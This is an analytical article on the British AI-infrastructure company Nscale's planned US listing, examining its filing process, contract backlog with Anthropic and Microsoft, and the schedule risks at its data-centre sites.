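Payne could increase his stake through a share award described in the prospectus, which comes to about 2.5% of Nscale's share capital and vests in stages between 2028 and 2032 (Young, 2026, *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float*). Share price targets determine 40% of the award, targets for deploying computing capacity another 40%, and other operational targets the rest. The $350 million in the headline is close to 2.5% of the March valuation of $14.6 billion. At a valuation of $35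 billion, the same shares would be worth $875 million. The award therefore gives Payne a stronger incentive to build quickly than to build profitably.

### From confidential draft to first trade

Nscale sent the SEC its first confidential draft on 17 February. SEC staff usually answer a first draft within about four weeks with a list of numbered comments. They may ask a company to define a term such as "contracted capacity", to explain when it counts revenue as earned, or to describe a risk more plainly. They check disclosure and don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC publishes the comments and the company's replies only after the registration has taken effect, so IPO buyers cannot read them in time.

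Nscale submitted its second draft in May, nearly three months after the first. The audit of the 2025 accounts and the reorganisation probably accounted for at least as much of that gap as the SEC's questions did.

Nscale filed publicly on 18 September. A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, so Nscale could have started its roadshow in early October. Towards the end of a roadshow, once SEC staff have no further comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration statement "effective", which makes it legal to complete sales. The board and the banks normally set the price that evening, and trading starts the next morning. The company then files the final prospectus, which fills in the details left blank in the earlier version.

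The accounts can also go out of date before the listing. For a domestic filer, they must be less than 135 days old when the registration takes effect. Nscale could use its figures to 30 June until 11 November, one day after Reuters relayed The Telegraph's report of a possible pause. It could use figures to 30 September until about mid-February. If Nscale lists in March, as the press expects, it will need audited accounts for the whole of 2026. KPMG will have to work fast, but the delay will benefit buyers by letting them see a full year in which Nscale was operating at a larger scale.

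### Why a British company filed Form S-1

Foreign companies usually register an American IPO on Form F-1, which comes with lighter duties and which the SEC reserves for "foreign private issuers". A company incorporated abroad loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it meets any one of three other conditions: most of its directors or most of its executives are US citizens or residents, most of its assets are in the United States, or it runs its business mainly from there.

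Nscale could plausibly fail this test. Aker's shares count as foreign, and Nvidia's don't count at all because they carry no votes, but Sandton and many of the other funds are American. CorpSignals lists a country of residence for five of Nscale Limited's eight directors, and three of those five live in the United States. Nscale's largest projects are there too. A company that passes the test may still choose the domestic forms. One that expects to fail in a year or two has good reason to choose them, since switching later means redoing its accounts and reporting.

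A domestic filer must prepare its accounts under American accounting rules, while a foreign issuer can use the international rules common in Europe. A domestic filer must also report quarterly, although the SEC has been considering half-yearly reports, and announce important events, such as the loss of a major contract, within four business days. It must follow American rules on shareholder votes and may not give material news to selected investors first. Foreign issuers are largely free of these duties. Form S-1 is clearly better for anyone who wants to follow construction delays and changes to the Anthropic contract.

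Nscale has lighter reporting requirements because it is an "emerging growth company", a status open to companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. It can show two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executive pay, and its auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on its internal financial controls. Leaving out 2023 matters little, since the business was then mostly bitcoin mining, but the lack of an opinion on controls matters more because the company has grown so fast. Nscale chose not to take the extra time it was allowed for adopting new accounting standards, which makes its accounts easier to compare with those of larger companies.

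### New York or London

In *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing* (Koopman, 2026), a source close to the company says it chose New York because the US has a deeper pool of capital and more investors who understand AI infrastructure, and that the choice was no judgement on London. Any company in Nscale's position would say this, but London's recent fundraising totals support the point about capital. All the IPOs in London in 2025 together raised roughly £2 billion, less than the $3 billion that Nscale wanted.

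New York also has listed companies to compare Nscale with. CoreWeave and Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, both trade there, and the analysts who follow them already have estimates of how fast GPUs lose value and what an hour of computing costs. London has no listed neocloud of similar size. But both companies are on Nasdaq, so this explains the choice of the United States better than the choice of the NYSE.

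The best argument for listing in London was index membership. At a valuation of $35 billion, or about £26 billion, Nscale would have ranked comfortably within the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, and funds that track the index would have had to buy its shares. The S&P 500, the main American equivalent, has long required members to be profitable and based in the US, so Nscale will probably go without that kind of automatic demand for years.

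British governments and regulators have tried to make London more attractive. Since November 2025, buyers of shares in newly listed companies have paid no stamp duty, normally 0.5%, for the first three years after listing. New prospectus rules also make it easier to raise money after a listing. Listed companies can now make full use of their shareholders' standing permissions to issue shares to existing owners without publishing a prospectus, but it is unclear whether investor bodies will support more than limited routine permissions (Clifford Chance, 2026). That uncertainty would worry a company that expects to sell shares often. Nscale's shareholders will have the same legal right of first refusal in New York, but English companies listed there usually ask for a five-year waiver before the IPO, and American investors rarely object.

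Nscale could have listed in both New York and London, but New York alone was the sensible choice for a first listing. Fermi, a Texan developer of data centres and power plants, listed on both Nasdaq and the London Stock Exchange in October 2025. A full London listing might have opened the way into the FTSE 100, but it would also have meant a second prospectus, a second regulator and two sets of rules for every announcement. Trading in dual-listed shares also tends to concentrate on one exchange. Nscale can still add London later, when it isn't trying to complete an IPO and finance several building sites at once.

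The British press treated the choice of New York as a loss. Koopman called it "another blow" to London's efforts to keep fast-growing technology companies, and noted that Nscale had promoted its British roots when selling AI infrastructure to Europe. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) was more doubtful about the company itself and described its potential as untested. Koopman's headline mistakenly gives the valuation as £35 billion (about $47 billion), but the article uses the correct currency. The mood probably did not improve in October, when Microsoft cancelled a British data centre project with Nscale, according to *Nscale IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026).

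Nscale's promise to stay in Britain also comes from Koopman's unnamed source, who says that the headquarters and ultimate parent will remain British and that the company has created 400 to 500 jobs in the country. The planned conversion into an English plc supports the claim about the parent, but Nscale is not obliged to keep its managers or new jobs in London. Moving the parent abroad would normally require 75% of the votes cast, so Oslo-based Aker could probably prevent it.

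## Judging what the customer contracts are worth

Nscale has little revenue, so its case to investors depends on what customers have agreed to pay it later. It put the total value of its contracts at $103.4 billion on 31 August 2026, more than 3,000 times its revenue for 2025. That total includes both machines that customers already use and buildings that don't exist yet. Some of the customers can end their contracts early.

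### How the total doubled in August

In early August The Next Web reported that Nscale was pitching its IPO on about $51 billion of contracted revenue. Four weeks later The Next Web put the figure at $103 billion. Most of the increase came from Anthropic, which signed agreements worth up to $44.6 billion on 26 August. The other $8 billion or so seems to have come from contracts with other AI developers, which The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* mentions but doesn't name.

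Total contract value is all the money customers would pay if every signed contract ran its full term, and the whole sum counts from the day of signing. Nscale reports two versions. "Active" value covers contracts already in operation, and "active and contracted" value adds those that Nscale has signed but not yet begun to serve. The December and August figures below come from EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), and the November figures come from Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026).

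| Date | Active | Active and contracted | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The active column is the better guide to Nscale's progress, because signing a contract doesn't increase it until the machines are working. It more than doubled in ten weeks during the autumn, while the total hardly moved, but it is still very small. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in Nscale's contracts were active at the end of August.

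A smaller figure of $56.4 billion is also cited for Nscale's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. This figure almost certainly excludes Anthropic. If it included Anthropic's $44.6 billion, only $11.8 billion would remain for all other customers, but Microsoft's contracts alone are worth about $43.8 billion. The August total without Anthropic is $58.8 billion, close to the smaller figure.

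The likely reason is that companies state unearned contract revenue as of the balance sheet date, here 30 June, and Anthropic signed eight weeks later. Accounting rules also exclude some sums that a total contract value can include. The $51 billion reported in early August doesn't quite fit this explanation, since it should have been at least as high as the June backlog. But it was a rounded press figure and may have come from an older document.

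Nscale has also told investors that it could reach annual revenue of about $18.1 billion, a figure it calls illustrative. This is the contract total divided by the average contract length, which The Energy Mag gives as 5.7 years, so it assumes a year in which every contract runs at full capacity. That cannot happen until Nscale finishes its site for Anthropic, in 2028 at the earliest, and by then customers will have used up part of the older contracts.

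### The Anthropic contract in numbers

Anthropic's contract covers about 460 MW at the Monarch campus in West Virginia for six years. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* reports that Aker, Nscale's largest shareholder, disclosed the contract in a regulatory announcement without naming the customer, and that Reuters then identified Anthropic. Nscale is to supply Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI chips, in the first of three buildings. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* gives late 2027 as the expected start for the first chips, while the prospectus gives a planned start in the first half of 2028. The contract covers about 6% of the roughly 8 GW that Nscale hopes to have at Monarch by 2031.

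Spread evenly over six years, $44.6 billion is about $7.4 billion a year, or $16 million per MW. One megawatt running all year comes to 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so Anthropic would pay about $1.84 for each kilowatt-hour of capacity. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it makes up roughly 4% of the price. Chips and buildings account for most of the rest.

Nscale's other contracts pay less, at $65 million per MW over their whole length ($58.8 billion for about 910 MW), compared with $97 million for Anthropic's. The difference is even larger per chip. Microsoft's first contract at Narvik pays about $2.70 per GPU per hour, if its $6.2 billion covers the 52,000 GPUs that Sacra lists for Norway. The contracts that Nscale added in August pay nearly $6, assuming they last six years on average. Newer chips probably explain most of this gap, because they do more work and cost more to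 buy.

Nscale could lose money on Anthropic's contract despite its high price. Nscale's illustrative figures include adjusted earnings of $13.6 billion on revenue of $18.1 billion, so running costs would take about a quarter of revenue. The margin is so high that these earnings must exclude the cost of the chips and buildings. If the same margin applies to Anthropic's contract, it will leave $33.5 billion after running costs. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion to build the site, which would leave at most about $3.5 billion to pay interest. If Nscale borrowed half of the $30 billion at 8% and repaid it in equal parts over six years, interest would come to $4.2 billion.

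On these rough numbers, Nscale would profit only after the contract ends, from whatever the buildings, power plant and used chips can still earn in the mid-2030s. This could work out, since buildings and power plants last for decades, and a renewal by Anthropic would help a lot. But investors can't assume that most of the $44.6 billion will reach shareholders.

### What has to happen before Anthropic pays

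Nscale must first raise the money, for which it had no binding commitments at the date of the prospectus. It then has to put up the building, start generating power on the site and obtain the chips. Nscale acknowledges, in a passage Dina quotes from Bloomberg, that Nvidia has no obligation to give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". After installation and testing, Anthropic has to accept the capacity.

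Under one of the agreements, the service term starts separately for each tranche, when Anthropic accepts it, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic accepted a tenth of the capacity in January 2028, for example, it would start paying about $60 million a month for that tenth and nothing for the rest. The rule also helps Nscale, because a tranche that starts six months late should still run for its full term. A delay therefore postpones revenue without reducing it, as long as Anthropic doesn't end the agreement.

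Nscale describes its contracts as take-or-pay, so a customer pays for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it. This would protect Nscale if Anthropic lost business in 2030 and needed fewer chips, but not if Nscale failed to deliver the capacity or keep it available, because the amount it can collect from Anthropic depends on both.

Eastmoney reports from Nscale's filings that Anthropic can also end the contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or doesn't bring the site into operation on time. 李 adds in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* that Anthropic may leave if Nscale doesn't meet strict standards for continuous supply.

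Whether Anthropic would use these rights depends mostly on the price of computing at the time. If Nscale missed a deadline in 2028 and Anthropic could rent equivalent capacity elsewhere for $12 million per MW per year instead of $16 million, leaving would save it about $1.8 billion a year, or $11 billion over six years. If the market price had risen to $20 million, leaving would cost it the same amount, and it would almost certainly wait for Nscale to finish. Anthropic is therefore most likely to leave when Nscale would have the most trouble finding another tenant at a good price. At $12 million, the same 460 MW would bring in $33 billion over six years, not much more than the minimum cost of building the site. Anthropic might also get a lower price just by threatening to leave.

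Customers can respond to late delivery by dropping a contract or agreeing to a new schedule, and both responses have been reported at CoreWeave. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its agreements with CoreWeave over missed deadlines, which CoreWeave denied. That November, CoreWeave said a data centre developer was running late, but that the affected customer had agreed to a new schedule that preserved the contract's value.

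Nscale's protection depends on details such as the length of any grace period after a missed date and whether Anthropic must pay if it leaves the contract. US rules require companies to file with their Form S-1 the contracts on which their business substantially depends. But companies may black out terms that would help competitors, often including prices and deadlines.

### Whether Anthropic can afford it

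Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its finances are public. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) took the main figures from Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million. Nscale's contract, at $7.4 billion a year, would equal about 11% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, which is affordable if the contract is considered on its own.

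Anthropic has many other commitments to meet besides its contract with Nscale. Its filing lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and Nscale's contract is 5% of that. If the spending were spread evenly over six years, which is a simplification, it would come to about $149 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue. Investors bought roughly $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, equal to about 9% of the total commitments.

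Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing fast to pay everyone. It may well do so. Its revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would double it. But growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter, and Nscale's capacity will not be ready for more than a year.

If Anthropic's growth did fall short, the company would have to decide which suppliers to drop. It has many, including the cloud company Fluidstack, with which it has a $50 billion deal, according to The Next Web. The cheapest contracts to leave would be those whose supplier had already missed a deadline, so finishing on time is also Nscale's best protection against a customer that runs short of money.

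### Microsoft and Figure

Microsoft is a much safer debtor. According to 李, it has signed several agreements with Nscale since late 2025, worth about $43.8 billion and running until 2033. That is around $6 billion a year, or 2% of Microsoft's $282 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year. Microsoft has long had the highest credit rating, so lenders will accept its contracts as security on good terms.

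Nscale announced in October 2025 that it would install about 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft at a 240 MW site in Texas, starting in the third quarter of 2026, and 12,600 at Sines in Portugal, starting in the first quarter. In April 2026, Microsoft added more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to its existing lease at Narvik, according to 杨. Because the capacity is spread over several sites, a delay at one would not hold up all of Microsoft's payments, whereas Anthropic's contract depends entirely on Monarch.

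It is less clear how easily Microsoft can leave its contracts. It cancelled a British project in October, which shows that it was able to leave at least one agreement. But Nscale's contract total was $2.4 billion higher in mid-November than at the end of August, so either the August total did not include the British project or new contracts more than made up for its loss.

Nscale also has a $3.5 billion contract with Figure, a Californian company that develops humanoid robots and needs computing power to train the models that control them. The contract makes up only about 3% of Nscale's total, but it is the weakest of the three. Figure had raised about $1.9 billion from investors by September 2025, just over half of what it has agreed to spend. To pay Nscale, it would have to raise much more money or sell a great many robots.

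Nscale is also taking a stake in Figure, which makes the contract harder to value. If Nscale pays a hypothetical $300 million in cash for the stake and Figure spends that money on Nscale's computing, the first $300 million of revenue from Figure is Nscale's own money coming back. If Nscale instead accepts shares in place of part of the rent, it gets less cash to repay its lenders. In either case, if Figure failed, Nscale would lose both the rent and the value of its stake.

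### Customers who changed their minds

Nscale's customers have changed their plans several times in 2026. In April OpenAI withdrew from renting capacity directly from Nscale in Norway, and Microsoft took over the capacity. OpenAI had been the best-known name in the project, and Sacra's profile of Nscale describes it as providing "anchor tenancy and credibility". OpenAI also left a British project with Nscale that month, and Google planned to take its place, according to 李.

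Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Monarch in March. Such letters usually do not oblige anyone to rent, and Microsoft withdrew over the summer during a review of its data centres. Google then looked at the site and declined after examining its own capital spending, The Next Web reported, citing Semafor. Anthropic was at least the third large company to consider the site. That may have given it leverage to demand exit rights, since Nscale wanted a large contract to show investors before its IPO.

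In November, Microsoft turned down an option to add 700 MW in Texas from late 2027. This should not have reduced Nscale's contract total, which ought to exclude options that customers haven't used, but it removed a good deal of possible growth. At $65 million per MW, the average for Nscale's contracts other than Anthropic's, 700 MW would have added about $45 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's contract.

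On 19 October EconoTimes' *Nscale Eyes $45 Billion Anthropic AI Deal Ahead of $30 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that Nscale was negotiating a $45 billion computing agreement with Anthropic. The two companies had already signed a $44.6 billion contract in August, so the article may describe that deal as still under negotiation. If the talks were about a further contract, Nscale probably hasn't signed it. Its contract total rose by only $2.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November, and early-December press reports of the postponed IPO mentioned only the August contract.

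### Scarce computing power or easy exits

Nscale argues in its prospectus that take-or-pay contracts give customers predictable prices and Nscale cash flows that last for years. The argument depends on computing power staying scarce, because customers who cannot easily find chips elsewhere will put up with delays and keep their contracts. There is good evidence that it was scarce in 2026. Nscale found new takers for the Norwegian capacity and for part of Monarch within months. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which gives it a strong reason to want a long contract at a fixed price.

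Sceptics emphasise that much of the total depends on a few customers and on sites Nscale has yet to build. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value. Nscale warns in the prospectus that it gets the great majority of its revenue from a few customers.

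Such dependence is normal for neoclouds. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's, according to Bloomberg estimates that 李 cites. CoreWeave still listed successfully. The Anthropic deal also made Nscale less dependent on any single customer, since Microsoft's contracts would have made up about 86% of the $51 billion reported in early August.

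But Microsoft and Anthropic are less independent of each other than they look. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Some of the capacity that Microsoft rents from Nscale may therefore serve Anthropic or OpenAI. If those companies bought less from Microsoft, it would still owe Nscale the rent but have less reason to sign new contracts or renew old ones.

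Nscale's reading is convincing for capacity that Microsoft already uses, and fairly convincing for Microsoft's unfinished sites. For the Anthropic contract, the sceptics have the better case, because Nscale hasn't secured the money the contract depends on. Scarcity in 2026 is also a poor guide to prices in 2028, when Anthropic's other suppliers will have opened many new data centres.

A buyer of the shares can allow for this by discounting each contract separately. Someone who expected Nscale to collect 90% of Microsoft's money, 50% of Anthropic's and 70% of everyone else's would count the $103.4 billion as about $72 billion. These percentages are only illustrative, and a single average doesn't show how the losses would occur. A slump in demand for AI would lower rental prices, make lenders more cautious and give Anthropic a reason to leave, all at about the same time.

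## Judging whether the data centres will be ready on time

Anthropic can leave its contract if Nscale opens Monarch too late, and Microsoft has already given up on a British site that had no electricity. Investors therefore have to judge whether Nscale's opening dates are realistic. Its record is poor at the large sites it is building itself and seems better where it rents space from others.

### What has to happen before a data centre opens

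A developer starts by buying or leasing land and applying for permits. Planning permission for a large data centre can take a year or more if neighbours object. A site that burns gas to make its own electricity also needs an air pollution permit.

Power usually causes the longest delay. Before connecting a large site, the grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the load, and it often has to build a substation or new lines. American projects wait four to seven years for a connection, according to *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, by the newsletter measuredai. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reports that some British projects wait close to ten.

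*The energy nexus*, by the law firm BCLP, cites a survey in which 48% of data centre developers named access to power as the biggest constraint on their schedules. The British queue for new connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, more than twice the country's peak demand. Many of the projects in it will never go ahead, but they can still hold up those behind them. A developer can avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually from gas, but then has to wait for engines and a pipeline.

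The building takes two to three years to construct, or some months if it consists of prefabricated modules, and work on it can continue while the developer waits for power. How much cooling it needs depends on the chips. A rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, by measuredai's figures, compared with 120 to 140 for the previous generation. A developer who switches to newer chips halfway through construction may have to redesign the pipes and wiring.

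The chips go in last because they lose value while they sit idle. Technicians connect them, fill the cooling loops and run everything at full load to find faulty parts. A data centre expert told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that another British project, supposedly two months from opening, would already need to have its equipment on site, since testing goes on for "weeks and weeks". The customer then runs its own tests before it accepts the capacity. A leak or an unstable network at this stage can delay a building that looks finished.

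### Running, contracted and "controlled" power

Nscale's prospectus puts the power it owns and controls at its data centres at more than 10 GW as of August 2026, according to 杨. Most of this power does not exist yet. Computer Weekly put Nscale's development pipeline at about 1.3 GW in early March, just before Nscale agreed to buy Monarch, so Monarch's planned 8 GW must make up most of the total. "Controlled" therefore seems to mean that Nscale holds the land and the right to generate or draw power there, even if no generator or cable is installed yet.

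Customers have signed up for much less. Nscale had 1.37 GW of active and contracted capacity on 31 August, according to EconoTimes. Earlier that month, The Next Web wrote that Nscale had 831 MW "today" and was pushing towards 10 GW. Most of the 831 MW must also be contracted rather than active, because the same article put the number of running chips at about 25,000. That would give each chip 33 kilowatts, ten times what Nscale allows per chip in Iceland.

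The power in use has to be estimated from the number of chips. Nscale's plans allow from 2.2 kilowatts per chip at Loughton to 3.3 in Iceland. At those rates, 25,000 chips need roughly 55 to 80 MW, which is 4% to 6% of the contracted capacity and less than 1% of the 10 GW.

The share of chips in operation also fell during August. Early in the month, about 25,000 of nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips were running, or 9%. By the end of the month, the total had risen to 461,000, mainly because of Anthropic, and the share had fallen to 5%. Nscale is trying to list at a much earlier stage than CoreWeave, which had about 590 MW running out of 2.9 GW contracted, or 20%, in September 2025, six months after its IPO.

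### Loughton

The data centre at Loughton, in Essex, was meant to be Nscale's showpiece in Britain. The site received outline planning approval in 2024, and Nscale hoped to finish by the end of 2026, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. On 16 September 2025 Nscale (2025) announced that Microsoft had committed to the site, and called the project the UK's largest AI supercomputer. It promised 50 MW of computing capacity, expandable to 90 MW, and 23,040 Nvidia chips delivered in the first quarter of 2027. The later date allowed Nscale to get Nvidia's latest chips, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*.

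Six months later, Nscale had apparently built nothing. According to The Next Web (2026), a Guardian reporter who visited in March 2026 found a working scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction. With about a year left, Nscale could no longer have put up a fixed building in time. It might have finished in time with prefabricated modules, but only if everything else had been ready.

Loughton Town Council had meanwhile asked Nscale for evidence that the site would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills. In July The Telegraph reported that the 90 MW grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By then Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for the power, but evidently no delivery date it could rely on.

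Nscale held talks about another source of power with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells that can produce electricity from natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. Fuel cells are quicker to install than a power line, but they need a large, steady gas supply and would probably have made the electricity more expensive.

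On 18 October The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had terminated its agreement to rent the capacity. Wheatley writes that grid officials had by then told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. In three months the expected delay had grown from an unspecified period after 2027 to at least three years.

Nscale replied that its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem did not affect its other contracts with Microsoft. It said it was still committed to Loughton and was exploring other power sources there, as well as other British sites. The point about the other contracts is fair, since none of those sites depends on the Essex grid. The commitment to Loughton means less, because Nscale has neither a customer nor a source of power for the site.

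Loughton's 50 MW would have been less than 4% of Nscale's contracted capacity, so its loss does little direct damage. It matters more as evidence of how reliable Nscale's announcements are. The company announced the delivery quarter, the number of chips and the customer about 18 months ahead, but did not secure the power in time. Investors should check whether every other site has a firm date for its power.

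Nscale's other British project did no better. The company promised up to 8,000 chips for OpenAI in north-east England by the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI left the project in April.

### Narvik, Ward County and Sines

The other large sites have better access to power, and most of their customers are still in place.

| Site | First phase | Promised start | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
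| Loughton, England | 50 MW | End of 2026, later early 2027 | No adequate grid power until the 2030s; Microsoft has left |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Probably late, with technical problems |
| Ward County, Texas | 240 MW | Third quarter of 2026, in stages | Chip loan closed on 31 August; probably late or only partly open |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 chips | First quarter of 2026 | Probably running; larger second phase due from late 2027 |
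| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW of generation | Early 2027, later late 2027 | First customer capacity due in the first half of 2028 |

Nscale and Aker announced the Narvik project in July 2025 with OpenAI as the main customer, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI announced a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Northern Norway has plenty of hydropower and few large users, so it is one of the easier places in Europe to get electricity. Baxtel's *Data Center News* reports that in May 2026 Nscale signed an agreement to buy power from the Swedish state company Vattenfall for the first phase at Kvandal, just outside Narvik.

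Even so, Nscale will almost certainly miss the original target. It had only about 25,000 chips running across all its sites at the end of August. In September it was operating only one site of its own, presumably the old one at Glomfjord, so Narvik had probably not opened by then.

Wheatley mentions leaks in the cooling system, regulatory hurdles and a fire at a Norwegian site under construction, very likely Narvik, but also lists the Norwegian project for Microsoft among those still believed to be on track. The problems deserve more weight than that listing because they are more specific. Leaks usually appear when technicians fill and test the system, so they may also mean that part of the site was close to opening.

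Nscale leases the Texas site from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin mining company, which saves time because bitcoin miners often already have a large grid connection. In October 2025, Nscale planned to start supplying Microsoft there in the third quarter of 2026 and to expand the site from 240 MW to 1.2 GW over time (Nscale, 2025). But it only closed the loan for the chips and liquid cooling on 31 August, a month before the end of that quarter. Unless it had paid for many of the chips some other way, it could have opened only a small part of the site on time. The expansion has become less urgent since Microsoft turned down its option on another 700 MW.

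Nscale brought more capacity into operation during the autumn. The value of its active contracts rose by $3.8 billion between the end of August and 12 November. At the price per chip in Microsoft's first Narvik contract, that would be about 32,000 chips, more than Nscale had running before. The new chips are most likely in Narvik and Ward County, which would mean both sites were late, but not very late.

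The project at Sines, where Nscale rents space in a data centre run by Start Campus, seems to have gone best. Nscale's quarterly revenue rose from about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the first chips at Sines were due, to just over $100 million in the second. At Narvik's price of $2.70 per chip per hour, the 12,600 chips promised to Microsoft would bring in about $74 million a quarter, so an opening around the end of March would explain the increase, though other new clusters could also have contributed.

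The second phase at Sines is much larger, with more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips from late 2027. It requires a second 200 MW building and for Nscale to invest an additional €695 million in shared infrastructure, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. The first phase's success is only partial evidence that the second will be ready on time, because Nscale will not be moving into a finished building again.

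### Monarch

Monarch is far larger than the other four sites and matters most to the share price, because Anthropic's whole contract depends on it. Nscale got the site by buying American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), a joint venture of the energy developer Fidelis and the investment firm 8090 Industries. Nscale announced in March that the deal included up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia, and that the staff of AIPCorp and Fidelis would form a new energy division in Houston. Morgan Stanley advised Nscale on the purchase, so the bank already knew Monarch when it became one of the lead banks for the IPO.

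Fidelis had been developing the site for more than three years, at first to produce hydrogen. So Nscale bought land, power agreements and a team that understands energy projects, but no buildings. The state had certified the campus as a microgrid, a local power system that can run without the public grid.

Under a 2025 state law, the certification prevents counties and towns from using zoning or building rules to stop the project, and exempts its electricity prices from regulation by the state utility commission. The Information writes that the law effectively blocks all local objections. Some people near the site have complained about potential noise, air pollution and light, but they can do much less about them than the residents of Loughton can.

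The first phase will run on 864 Caterpillar gas engines of 2.5 MW each, or 2.16 GW in total, according to measuredai. The campus should need about 1.8 GW at its peak, which leaves 144 engines spare to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Nscale needs this margin because it has no grid connection as backup and Anthropic's contract sets strict standards for continuous supply. Batteries will smooth out the rapid changes in power use typical of AI training.

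Nscale can open the campus in stages. Each of the three planned buildings has four wings, and each wing needs 150 MW at its peak and gets its own group of 72 engines. Caterpillar plans to deliver the engines between September 2026 and August 2027. If deliveries are even, enough engines for one wing will arrive each month.

The 2 GW planned for the first half of 2028 is generating capacity. Nscale markets 1.35 GW of the first phase as computing capacity, or 450 MW per building, so Anthropic's 460 MW takes up roughly one building. The other two buildings have no announced tenant, since Microsoft withdrew and Google declined, and finishing them before finding one would be a large risk for Nscale. An investor assessing the Anthropic contract can largely ignore the 2 GW target and follow the progress of the first building and its 288 engines.

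Monarch's dates have already slipped. In April a builder expected the first phase to operate in early 2027 (Ross, 2026, *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). That was implausible, because Caterpillar was not due to finish delivering the engines until August 2027. When Microsoft signed its letter of intent, Nscale planned to deliver the first computing capacity in late 2027, but the prospectus gives the first half of 2028 for Anthropic.

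Site work began in the spring. On 11 July heavy rain overwhelmed the site's drainage controls and sent muddy water into neighbouring homes. The state's environmental regulator ordered repairs and stopped earthworks in another part of the site, where construction had begun before the required sediment controls were in place (WVDEP, 2026). The stoppage probably caused little delay, but the early start suggests the builders were in a hurry.

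In mid-September, as Nscale filed its prospectus, the site manager told a local reporter that ground works were continuing and that construction of the buildings would start soon (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*). Nscale had signed its contract with Anthropic three weeks earlier, for space in a building it had not started to put up.

If a fixed building takes two to three years from the first ground works, Monarch's first one should be ready between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Installing and testing the chips adds weeks or months, although Nscale can do this wing by wing. One or two wings could therefore start operating in the first half of 2028 if the work goes as fast as such projects normally do, but the schedule leaves almost no room for mistakes. A start in late 2028 or early 2029 looks more likely, even if Nscale soon raises the construction money it still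 lacked in September.

The gas supply and the permits could cause further delays. The utility Hope Gas is building a 30-mile pipeline to the campus and aims to finish it by the end of 2026. In June the state was still reviewing permits for the pipeline, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). The developers applied on 20 April for the permit to build the power plant, and WVDEP's *NSR Permit Applications* still listed the application that summer.

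The engines could emit up to 11 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) reports that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, identified the project in November as a likely major source of pollution. Although West Virginia can stop a county from blocking the campus, the engines remain subject to federal air pollution law, so opponents could still challenge the permit in court.

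### Does owning the power save time?

Nscale argues that a company that controls its land, power and buildings can deliver faster. When it announced the Monarch purchase, it called access to power a key bottleneck in building AI computing. The site's developers had marketed it as able to serve large cloud companies "faster than the grid", according to measuredai. Payne told the Financial Times in October 2025 that the availability of power was a larger risk than demand, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. Power did later become a problem at Loughton. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* supports Nscale's general argument, stating that developers who control when their energy arrives have a growing advantage over those who wait for a utility.

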